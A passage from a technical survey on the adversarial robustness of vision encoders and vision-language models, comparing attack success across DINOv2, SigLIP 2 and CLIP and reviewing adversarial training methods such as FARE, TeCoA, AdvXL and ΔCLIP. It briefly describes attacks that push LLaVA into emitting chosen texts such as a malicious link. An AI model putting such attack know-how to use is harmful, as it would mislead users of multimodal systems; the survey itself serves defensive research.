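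- translucent grids of nested polygons, in seven versions
- objects cut out of their photographs and placed on black or noisy backgrounds
- ImageNet-C, a set of 19 corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths
- ImageNet-R, 30,000 paintings, sketches and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes

The attack success rate is the share of images a model classifies correctly before the change but gets wrong after it. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the reported rate is an estimate based on the relative drop in accuracy, which understated the true rate by about three points when checked. The overall score is the mean of the six family averages.

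| Model | Parameters | Training images | Mean attack success | ImageNet-R only | Most harmful single version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 1.14 billion | 142 million | 10.3% | 17.9% | 26.6% |
| DINOv2, smallest | 23 million | 142 million | 32.6% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| SigLIP 2 SO400 | 1.14 billion | 22 billion | 15.6% | 4.0% | 65.9% |
| SigLIP 2 B | 375 million | 22 billion | 29.8% | 8.8% | 85.4% |
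| Swin V2-L, trained on labels | 198 million | 14 million | 16.8% | 29.7% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 400 million | 26.5% | 11.0% | 78.2% |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 billion | 22 billion | 32.0% | 15.1% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-50, trained on labels | 26 million | 1.2 million | 47.5% | 56.5% | 99.6% |

### Data, size and curation

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the number of training images, x, and another to the logarithm of the number of parameters, p:

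attack success = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀ x

attack success = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀ p

The attack success rate is about 3.2 points lower with ten times more data and about 13.4 points lower with ten times more parameters.

The data formula explains little about DINOv2's results. The models were trained on 142 million images, and the base-10 logarithm of that number is 8.15, so the formula predicts 55.53 − 3.16 × 8.15, or about 30%. The largest model scored 10.3% and the smallest 32.6%. Both were trained on the same images, so the number of images cannot explain the gap. The size formula does better on the gap, predicting 20% for the largest and 43% for the smallest, but all four DINOv2 models still scored 10 to 15 points better than it predicts.

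The two formulas also overlap, because developers usually train larger networks on larger datasets. The correlation between data and model size in this sample is 0.59. A joint fit gives

attack success = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀ x − 12.53 log₁₀ p,

which attributes about 2.7 of the 3.2 points to the larger networks that come with more data. This probably understates the value of data. Two CLIP models in the study share a network design and a method of collecting images, but one learned from 400 million pairs and the other from 2.5 billion. Attack success fell from 27.1% to 24.3%, which works out at 3.5 points for a tenfold increase. That is a single pair, but the joint fit has no error bars and rests on only 36 models.

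The parameter counts are also imperfect because they appear to include the text network for models trained on captions. A CLIP ViT-B/16 counts as 150 million parameters, while the same kind of image network trained on labels counts as 88 million. PaliGemma's 2.9 billion parameters include a language model, which may be why it scored 32% when the size formula predicts 14%.

Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's results to curation, the selection of training images for quality and variety. SigLIP 2's training set is about 155 times larger but less curated, and the largest DINOv2 model still has a lower average attack success rate. Across the sample, models trained on web-crawled data had an attack success rate about 6.6 points higher than models trained on the same number of images from other sources.

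No experiment in the study varied curation alone, though, and DINOv2 also differs in its pretraining objective. Its lead over SigLIP 2 depends on the two overlay families, which make up a third of the score. Over the other four families, SigLIP 2 SO400 averages 9.2% and the largest DINOv2 averages 10.0%. SigLIP 2 does far better on artistic renditions, perhaps because web collections contain many drawings and paintings. SigLIP 2 may also be capable of better results, since its clean accuracy in this set-up was 74.1%, well below its predecessor's 80.8%.

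Filtering can also create a weakness. A CLIP model trained on two billion quality-filtered image-text pairs resisted the faintest circle overlay better than the model trained on 400 million pairs, with an attack success rate of 15.0% compared with 23.2%. Under the strongest overlay, the model trained on two billion pairs did worse, at 87.7% compared with 83.0%. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

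The pretraining objective seems to matter less. Attack success rates averaged 27.9% for models trained on captions, 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for models trained on labels. Among the self-supervised models alone, the rates ranged from 10.3% to 66%, so knowing that an encoder is self-supervised doesn't help much in predicting how vulnerable it is.

### A small check with people

To test whether an overlay leaves the picture recognisable, Zimmerli and colleagues asked six people to sort pictures into ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, with 25 pictures at each overlay strength. They used one of the most harmful polygon grids and limited the models to the same ten classes.

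| | No overlay | Opacity 64 of 255 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 100% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on a simpler grid | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |

The paper concludes that people are more robust at every strength, but its figures support this only for the strongest overlay, and DINOv2-B outperformed people at the faintest. The check shows that the grid leaves these objects recognisable. It doesn't cover the circle overlay, which did the most harm to DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, or the finer distinctions among 1,000 classes.

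The last row shows the risk of relying on scale. Three epochs of training with a grid over half the pictures brought a ResNet-50 level with an encoder more than three times its size. The protection carried over to new shapes and rotations of the grid but weakened when the colours changed.

### Why these scores are not worst cases

Zimmerli and colleagues tested every model with the same prepared image changes, without optimising them against any particular model. A real attacker would at least pick the most harmful version, which alone raises attack success from 10.3% to 26.6% for the largest DINOv2 and from 15.6% to 65.9% for SigLIP 2 SO400. An attacker who tried every version on each picture would succeed at least as often. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact model, because the same version tended to be the most harmful across a whole model family.

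Attackers who can use gradients are far stronger still. DINOv2's accuracy fell to zero when Kaufmann and colleagues attacked it with parts of AutoAttack. Malik and colleagues found that attacks with an ℓ_∞ budget of 4/255 cut the captioning score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP from 121.3 to 12.9.

Even an optimised attack can make the wrong encoder look more robust if it stops too early. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 frozen encoders, each with a linear classifier on top, at a small ℓ_2 budget of 0.25. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct answers under ten PGD steps but only 8.4% under 200. A small DINO encoder lost 2.0 points between the two tests. Seventeen of the 42 lost at least 20 points, and the ten-step results did not predict which ones would (the rank correlation was −0.006).

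The longer test took 41 GPU-hours for the whole pool, compared with about two for the short one. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the short test. They measure damage as the fall in the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, and define

drift = (damage from PGD − damage from one gradient step) / damage predicted by a linear approximation.

High drift means the search keeps finding harm that the first step missed, so more steps will probably find more. Drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss. If there were time to run the longer test on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would catch 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while choosing by accuracy on the short test would catch five.

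### Self-supervised encoders under optimised attacks

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) isolated the effect of the pretraining objective better by holding the network and data mostly constant. It compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 models with one trained on labels, all pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. These encoders are small by current standards. The attacks included changes computed for each image and "universal" ones, which apply the same change to every image in the dataset. The table gives scores for five of the eight models before and after attack, with the encoder frozen.

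| Pretraining | ImageNet | Other classification tasks | Segmentation | Detecting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 76.1 → 34.5 | 74.6 → 31.2 | 74.2 → 16.5 | 86.1 → 18.0 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 80.5 → 40.3 | 76.2 → 19.9 | 87.3 → 18.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 → 36.5 | 80.3 → 37.8 | 76.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 21.9 |
| SwAV | 75.3 → 32.6 | 79.2 → 32.4 | 76.5 → 19.2 | 86.6 → 20.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 → 32.1 | 73.1 → 33.0 | 75.6 → 19.3 | 87.7 → 13.1 |

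The attacked scores are averages over several attacks, so the worst-case scores are lower. The paper reports a consistent advantage for self-supervision on ImageNet, but three of the seven self-supervised models, including DINO, were less accurate under attack than the label-trained one. In segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, all eight models lost roughly three quarters of their score. Çağatan and colleagues suspect that the attacks exploit the segmentation layers more than the encoder. In detecting people, the label-trained model ranked in the middle. It ranked last on COCO, a second detection dataset, so self-supervision kept its advantage there.

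No pretraining objective was best for every architecture. DINO lost 55% of its accuracy with a ResNet-50 and 42% with a larger vision transformer, while MoCoV3 lost 46% with the ResNet and 61% with a transformer of similar size. Longer training had little effect on robustness to attacks computed for each image.

In their results, the models' losses on ImageNet also closely matched those on other classification datasets when the encoder stayed frozen (a rank correlation of 0.93), but poorly predicted losses in segmentation and detection. Fine-tuning on the other classification datasets weakened the match. For per-picture attacks, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.12. A developer who plans to fine-tune the whole encoder, or to use it for segmentation or detection, therefore has to test the finished system.

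### Everyday edits

Some products compare embeddings directly, so a shift in the embedding can cause problems even when a classifier would still give the right label. Liu and colleagues measured this shift for four CLIP and two DINOv2 encoders under nine edits, each at five settings. Their measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all edited versions of a picture. It is 0 if the edits leave the embedding unchanged and 1 if they scatter it evenly in all directions.

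Vision transformers were more stable than ResNets of similar size. The larger DINOv2 was more stable than the smaller one, but the larger CLIP models were generally less stable than the smaller ones. This seems to conflict with Zimmerli and colleagues' results, where attacks succeeded less often on OpenAI's larger CLIP ViT-L/14 (26.5%) than on its smaller ViT-B/32 (42.8%). Both results can hold if the larger model keeps its classes further apart, so that an embedding can move further without changing the label. For a filter that blocks near-copies of a photo, how far the embedding moves matters more than whether the label changes.

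Neither DINOv2 nor CLIP was more stable under every edit. For networks of the same size, JPEG compression gave a radius of 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, while defocus blur gave 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Blur cut CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by up to 9.4 points, and a linear classifier on the largest DINOv2 lost at most 4.4 points under any edit. Edits with a larger radius generally reduced accuracy more, so a developer can measure the radius on unlabelled images to find which edits are likely to cause errors.

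Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 images to bring the embeddings of JPEG-compressed copies closer to those of the originals. A second loss term kept the original embeddings in place. The encoder became more stable, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. They sampled the compression settings at random, so the result does not show that the encoder resists an attacker who searches for the worst settings.

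### Evidence on SigLIP 2 and DINOv3

Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on misleading words, ImageNet-A and pictures from evolved prompts. The SigLIP 2 models did best overall, leading in both classification and segmentation.

DINOv3 largely fixes DINOv2's weakness on artistic renditions. Siméoni and colleagues report that it scores 10 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet-R and 13 points higher on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. It is comparable with SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-R, better than it on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and the best on ImageNet-C of the encoders they compared. The DINOv3 model they tested has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 times as many images as DINOv2, so these results don't show how much of the gain over DINOv2 came from size, data or method.

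Two detectors of manipulated images give further evidence. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) found a DINOv3-based detector much more stable than its rivals under compression, downscaling, noise and blur, and suggests that DINOv3's training on altered views may be the reason. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), strong noise lowered a DINOv3 model's F1 score for marking altered areas only from 0.907 to 0.892. That model used LoRA, which worked better than full fine-tuning (average F1 of 0.770 against 0.681). However, Pulfer and colleagues found that LoRA left DINOv2 open to attacks prepared on the public encoder.

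All these tests use fixed changes or existing pictures. No comparison of SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 under optimised attacks appears to have been published.

### Picking the starting model

Within the DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 family, a builder should choose the largest encoder that the product's compute budget allows. A larger encoder uses more compute on every image, whereas pretraining on more or better-chosen data improves an encoder of a given size without adding to that compute.

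Which encoder family to choose should depend on the changes listed in the threat model. DINOv2 is the safer choice against overlays, and SigLIP 2 is safer against drawings and paintings. DINOv3 looks promising for both, but Zimmerli and colleagues' overlay tests predate it. Zero-shot classification requires an image encoder paired with a text encoder, which favours SigLIP 2. The builder of a product that uses it should then test the encoder separately against misleading words in images.

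None of these ordinary encoders is a defence by itself against attackers who can optimise their changes. Huang and colleagues also tested four adversarially trained encoders, including a CLIP ViT-L/14. At the same small budget, none lost any accuracy when the attack increased from 10 steps to 200.

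## Adversarial training of foundation-scale encoders

A developer who needs an encoder that withstands optimised attacks can use attacked images to fine-tune an existing encoder or to train a new one from the start. Fine-tuning takes little computation, and products built on the old encoder can often switch to the fine-tuned one without retraining. Training from the start takes hundreds of times more computation but has produced much higher robust accuracy, especially on images unlike those in ImageNet.

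CLIP's original training went through 400 million images 32 times, for a total of 12.8 billion. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the model by going through ImageNet twice, for a total of about 2.6 million images, with ten attack steps per image. Each attack step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training pass, so each image needed about eleven times the usual compute. Because the fine-tuning used only 0.02% as many images, it took roughly 0.2% of CLIP's original training compute. Repeating the whole training with ten attack steps would take about eleven times the original compute, so anyone who trains from scratch has to find ways to reduce it.

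### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats CLIP's zero-shot classification as an ordinary classifier and trains it adversarially. Let φ be the image encoder and tₖ the text embedding of "a photo of" class k. The score for class k is fₖ(x) = cos(φ(x), tₖ), and the loss for a picture x with label y is

L_TeCoA(x, y) = −log [ exp f_y(x) / Σₖ exp fₖ(x) ].

PGD perturbs each image within an ℓ_∞ ball to raise this loss, and training then updates only the encoder φ to lower it, keeping the text embeddings fixed. The encoder thus learns to match attacked images to the correct class texts.

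Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the loss. It involves only the texts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so training can distort how images relate to any other text. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding. Training could double one embedding's length and halve another's without affecting the loss, but a vision-language model that uses the raw embeddings would receive very different input.

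Their alternative, FARE, keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original encoder and uses the loss

L_FARE(x) = max over z with ‖z − x‖_∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂².

PGD searches for the altered picture whose embedding is furthest from a target, the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture, and the weight update then moves the altered picture's embedding back toward that target. A frozen copy of the original encoder supplies the target, so FARE needs neither labels nor a text encoder. The set PGD searches includes the clean picture, so a small loss also means that clean pictures keep nearly their old embeddings. Software built on the old embeddings can then use the new encoder without retraining.

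Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the cosine similarity between a picture and any text changes by at most

2 ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖₂ / max(‖φ(x)‖₂, ‖φ₀(x)‖₂).

If the longer of the two embeddings has length 10 and they lie 0.5 apart, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. LLaVA reads the encoder's patch vectors instead of this single embedding, so the bound doesn't cover it directly, but in experiments, swapping the encoder still made LLaVA more robust. With ordinary CLIP, an otherwise unchanged LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets fell from 76.2 on clean pictures to 1.0 under attack at 4/255. With FARE-4, trained at 4/255, the average fell from 65.0 to 26.3, and with TeCoA-4 from 55.2 to 24.0. With a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, the average was higher on clean pictures, at 71.1, but only 20.1 under the same attack.

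The two methods compare differently across studies of zero-shot classification. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports similar average robust accuracies over 15 datasets at 1/255, with 31.3% for TeCoA and 30.9% for FARE. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* trained both on COCO, a smaller set of captioned photographs, and FARE scored 21.6% to TeCoA's 16.5% at 4/255. COCO has far fewer object classes than ImageNet, which probably hurts TeCoA because TeCoA learns only from class names. FARE has a more consistent advantage in preserving clean performance.

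### Fine-tuning on captions from the web

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that the labelled images and the classification loss cause part of the damage. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's contrastive training on a million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, a public web dataset. For each batch of 256 pairs, PGD alters all the images together to raise the contrastive loss, and the weight update then lowers it.

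The fuller version adds two penalties because web captions are noisy and the attacks can badly distort the embeddings. The first keeps the embeddings of attacked pictures close to those of the clean pictures and to the original encoder's output. The second does the same for the matching probabilities between pictures and captions. Xing and colleagues used a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and two attack steps with a budget of 1/255. The table gives averages over 14 datasets other than ImageNet.

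| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The embedding penalty mainly preserved clean accuracy, and the probability penalty mainly improved robustness. Xing and colleagues also captioned ImageNet images with a vision-language model and fine-tuned on the results. This improved on the class-label methods, but by less than the web pairs did, so both the loss and the variety of images seem to matter. However, AdvFLYP was less accurate on ImageNet itself. It scored 31.2% there under attack, while PMG-AFT, which descends from TeCoA and was trained on ImageNet, scored 39.4%.

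In a comparison with AdvFLYP, TGA-ZSR scored 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, so the PGD test overstated its robustness. AdvFLYP remained robust under AutoAttack at 1/255, its training budget, but its robustness fell to about 4% at 4/255.

Two other fine-tuning papers also use small perturbation budgets. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average gain of 6.4% over FARE, mainly at 1/255, and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains and tests at 2/255. Their results are weak evidence of how these encoders would perform at 4/255.

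Combining captions with FARE's loss also helps. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning* pulls each attacked image's embedding towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch, while a second term keeps it near the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. At 2/255, average zero-shot accuracy was 33.7% with the caption term alone, 37.7% with the embedding term alone and 38.9% with both, so most of the benefit comes from staying close to the original encoder. Staying close may also limit how robust the new encoder can become, because the original was not trained to keep its embeddings stable under attack.

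### AdvXL's low-resolution training

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, presents AdvXL, a method that does most of its training on small images with weak attacks, followed by a short final stage on full-size images with stronger attacks. Shrinking an image from 224 to 112 pixels across reduces the number of patches to a quarter, which cuts the computation to about a quarter.

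The tests of each saving used a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet. With full-size images throughout, clean accuracy was 75.5% and accuracy under 20 PGD steps was 54.5%. Shrinking the images for the first stage lowered these by 2.5 and 2.0 points. Randomly removing three quarters of each image's patches saved as much computation but lowered them by 8.2 and 8.0 points. One attack step in the first stage gave the same final robustness as three, with half the computation. Skipping the full-size stage lowered accuracy under attack from 52.5% to 39.3%.

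The larger runs used captioned web images, which have no class labels, so Wang, Li and colleagues trained the image encoder with CLIP's contrastive loss and a frozen text encoder. PGD alters the images to make them match their captions less well. A larger text encoder made almost no difference. Training for all the models below ended with 38.4 million full-size images, counting repeats.

| Network | Training data besides ImageNet | Pictures in the first stage, with repeats | Relative computation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
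|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million pictures | 256 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
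| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion pictures | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Replacing ViT-L with ViT-H raised robustness by only 0.2 points with ImageNet alone but by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K, so larger networks need more data to improve robustness much. More varied data also helped by itself, as ViT-L gained 1.4 points from ImageNet-21K even when it saw the same number of images.

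The biggest AdvXL models, ViT-H and the billion-parameter ViT-g, began training on images 84 pixels across, with two attack steps. An image has 36 patches at that size, 256 at 224 pixels and 576 at 336. The models then trained on ImageNet at 224 pixels and briefly at 336, with three steps. Based on the number of patches and passes, the low-resolution stage still took about nine tenths of the computation because it covered so many images. The ViT-g run used about 12 times the computation of the previous record holder. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that without these savings it would have needed about 20 times more computation than it used.

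### ΔCLIP's three stages

AdvXL's final stage turns the network into an ImageNet classifier. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) kept the contrastive loss throughout training so that people could use the encoder with any text. They trained their model, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B in three stages, each with larger images and a longer attack than the last.

| Stage | Picture width | PGD steps | ℓ_∞ budget | Pictures seen | Estimated share of computation |
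|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 52% |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28% |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 20% |

The shares are estimates based on the number of patches and passes. The last stage uses 336-pixel images because LLaVA-1.5 takes images of that size. Half the captions came from the web, and a model wrote the other half, which gave richer text. The training also included a captioning loss, which improved both clean accuracy and robustness in early experiments. The text encoder came from an ordinary training run on the same schedule and stayed frozen.

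ΔCLIP took about a week to train on a TPU v4-512 pod, which has 256 of Google's AI chips, for a total of about 1,800 chip-days. AdvFLYP needed only one graphics card.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested FARE, TeCoA and ΔCLIP under the same attack, with a budget of 4/255. Each encoder classified images by comparing them with text for each class.

| Encoder | Network and picture width | What it learned from ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
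|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Nothing | 76.6% | 0% |
| FARE-4 | ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | Pictures | 70.8% | 35.4% |
| TeCoA-4 | ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | Pictures and class names | 74.9% | 42.5% |
| ΔCLIP | ViT-H/14, 336 pixels | Nothing | 74.8% | 60.0% |

ΔCLIP leads TeCoA by 17.5 points, even though TeCoA trained on ImageNet's classes. The robust figures come from 1,000 random images, so each has a margin of error of about three points, far smaller than the lead. The attack used two of AutoAttack's four parts, and the other two could only lower the figures.

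The gap is wider outside ImageNet. On nine other datasets in the same study, covering subjects such as cars, flowers and aircraft, clean accuracy averaged 73.0% for ΔCLIP, 56.6% for FARE-4 and 47.8% for TeCoA-4. Under attack, the averages were 56.3%, 23.8% and 23.3%. On car models, ΔCLIP scored 88.0% under attack and FARE-4 scored 12.7%. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet because its pictures are too uniform. ΔCLIP did worse on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures. It scored 5.0% there under attack, less than FARE-4 or TeCoA-4, and its clean accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for ordinary CLIP.

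ΔCLIP's network is about twice as large as the others, and it used larger images, far more training data and a larger budget in its last stage. This comparison therefore cannot show how much of its lead comes from training adversarially from the start. The larger images also give the attacker 2.25 times as many colour values to change, so they don't only favour the defender.

AdvXL's results belong in a separate comparison because its final training used ImageNet labels. Its ViT-g reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, under the full AutoAttack on 5,000 images. The previous record for robust accuracy was 59.6%. It also set records under ℓ_2 and ℓ_1 attacks. The weights of the ViT-g and the slightly weaker ViT-H are available on the project's code page (UCSC-VLAA, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024), so other developers can start from either without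 repeating the training.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, later reported 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. They trained on generated images and found that the loss could start to oscillate, which led to overfitting to the training attacks. If they used the standard 5,000 test images and the 4/255 budget, their model correctly classified 27 more images under attack than AdvXL did. Their result may still be the record at the end of 2026.

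### Robust encoders inside a vision-language model

A high score on ImageNet doesn't guarantee that an encoder will serve a vision-language model well. To check this before training the whole system, Malik and colleagues devised a cheap test. They freeze the robust encoder φ_r and learn a single matrix W that makes Wφ_r(x) point in the same direction as CLIP's embedding of x, by minimising

1 − cos( Wφ_r(x), φ_CLIP(x) ).

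They then attack the combination on zero-shot classification. AdvXL models keep much of CLIP's ability, while networks trained only on ImageNet labels do poorly.

Full LLaVA training largely confirmed this. The table gives average scores on two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, first on clean images and then under the strongest attack tested at 8/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

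| Encoder | Data for adversarial training | Captions, clean → attacked | Questions, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP ViT-L | None | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.5% → 0% |
| FARE-4 ViT-L | ImageNet pictures | 87.6 → 13.0 | 48.5% → 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet with labels | 54.3 → 7.3 | 36.6% → 10.1% |
| AdvXL ViT-g | Web pairs, then ImageNet with labels | 85.7 → 34.4 | 45.8% → 22.4% |
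| AdvXL ViT-L without the ImageNet stage | Web pairs | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9% → 25.9% |

The model in the last row has the same network size as CLIP and FARE-4, and Malik and colleagues retrained FARE-4 at that model's resolution, 336 pixels. Size and resolution therefore cannot explain the model's lead over FARE-4. This supports the view that large-scale adversarial pretraining is the main cause.

It also beats the much larger ViT-g, so AdvXL's ImageNet stage seems to harm the encoder for this use. A comparison at equal size supports this, since skipping that stage with the ViT-H raised the average caption score from 82.9 to 100.0 on clean pictures and from 32.9 to 44.2 under attack. The encoder with the best ImageNet score was therefore not the best choice for this use.

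Adversarial training can also continue while the language model learns to use the encoder. PGD alters each image to make the correct answer less likely, and training then raises that answer's probability. When Malik and colleagues did this to a LLaVA model with ordinary CLIP, its caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both scores were still zero under the strongest attack.

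The likely reason is that only the projection layer and the language model were trained. The attacker could still make the frozen encoder output almost anything, so the language model received embeddings with little reliable information about the image. It could reduce its loss by relying less on the image, which would also hurt its answers on clean images. Wang, Xie and colleagues also trained the encoder, at a twentieth of the usual learning rate, but their model still collapsed when it started from ordinary CLIP. FARE and TeCoA start from the same fragile encoder and succeed, but they train the whole encoder directly to resist attacks on its embedding.

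With the robust AdvXL ViT-L, the same training helped a little. Under the strongest attack, the caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, while the clean scores fell by 4.0 and 2.5 points. The encoder did best when frozen, and updating it as well lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1.

The extra training may matter more when the attacker wants a particular output. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce one of six exact texts, such as a link to a malicious site, using ten pictures for each text. At 4/255, the attack always succeeded against ordinary CLIP and never against FARE-4 or TeCoA-4. At 16/255, it succeeded in 65% of attempts against FARE-4 and 27% against TeCoA-4, but only 3% against ΔCLIP with adversarial training of the whole system at 8/255. TeCoA's results partly overstate its resistance, because its captions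 often had little to do with the picture, and an irrelevant answer counts as a failed attack.

### Why the inner attack stays norm-bounded

Every method here, from TeCoA to ΔCLIP, trains only against pixel changes inside an ℓ_∞ ball. More data and larger networks have affected how well encoders resist those changes, but none of these training runs included attacks that warp, recolour or cover an image. In principle, PGD over a warp's parameters could replace PGD over pixels in any of the losses.

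Computation is the main obstacle. Training ΔCLIP took a week with only two to four attack steps per image. On the same hardware, ten steps at every stage would take about three weeks. Running ten steps for each of eight kinds of attack, then training on the most harmful result for each image, would take more than five months. Picking one kind of attack at random for each image would avoid most of that computation, but the encoder would see each kind less often. Rotations and shifts would also need a grid or random search instead of PGD.

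AdvXL and ΔCLIP save compute by doing most of their training on shrunken images, which also suits pixel noise better than other changes to an image. A budget of 4/255 limits each colour value in the same way at any resolution. But a one-pixel warp in an image 84 pixels wide corresponds to a four-pixel warp at 336, so the trainer would have to rescale the warp budget at each stage. Thin lines and small lettering may also vanish when the image shrinks, in which case the encoder has to learn about them in the short, compute-heavy final stage.

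Attacks beyond norm-bounded perturbations can also make an image's caption false. A faint pixel change leaves "a red car beside a stop sign" true, but recolouring the car or covering the sign makes it false. Contrastive training on the altered image and original caption would then teach the encoder to ignore a difference that the text describes, and nobody can check billions of captions by hand.

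## Whether norm-bounded training helps against other attacks

Training on warps, stickers and recolourings at the scale of billions of images would take far more compute than training on ℓ_∞ noise alone. A developer could avoid the extra training if an encoder that withstands ℓ_∞ noise also withstood other changes. There is good evidence that it withstands other kinds of faint pixel noise, but the evidence weakens as the changes look less like noise. Norm-bounded training makes encoders worse on hard, unaltered photographs.

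### Other norms

Attacks bounded in ℓ_2 or ℓ_1 are the easiest test because, like ℓ_∞ attacks, they add pixel changes to the original picture, and they differ only in how they measure the size of those changes. Singh and colleagues trained networks only against ℓ_∞ changes of up to 4/255. They then ran AutoAttack on the networks with the same ℓ_∞ limit, with an ℓ_2 limit of 2 and with an ℓ_1 limit of 75.

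Accuracy under the two unseen norms depended heavily on a small part of the network, its first step. A vision transformer starts by turning patches of the image into vectors, and ConvNeXt also starts from patches. Singh and colleagues replaced this step in both with a convolutional stem, a few layers that slide small filters across the image and gradually shrink it. The stem adds about 3% to the size of a small vision transformer and almost nothing to a ConvNeXt.

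| Network | First step | Clean | ℓ_∞ | ℓ_2 | ℓ_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patches | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional stem | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | Patches | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional stem | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B, shorter training | Patches | 73.3% | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% |
| ViT-B, shorter training | Convolutional stem | 74.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 31.2% |

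In the two small networks, the stem raised ℓ_∞ accuracy by one and four points, but accuracy under each unseen norm by 10 to 13 points. In the larger ViT-B, the ℓ_2 gain shrank to about two points and ℓ_1 accuracy fell by two points, so the stem may matter less for foundation-scale encoders. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps. A developer also can't simply attach one to a public encoder, because Singh and colleagues started the new stem from random weights and needed 100 epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training could begin.

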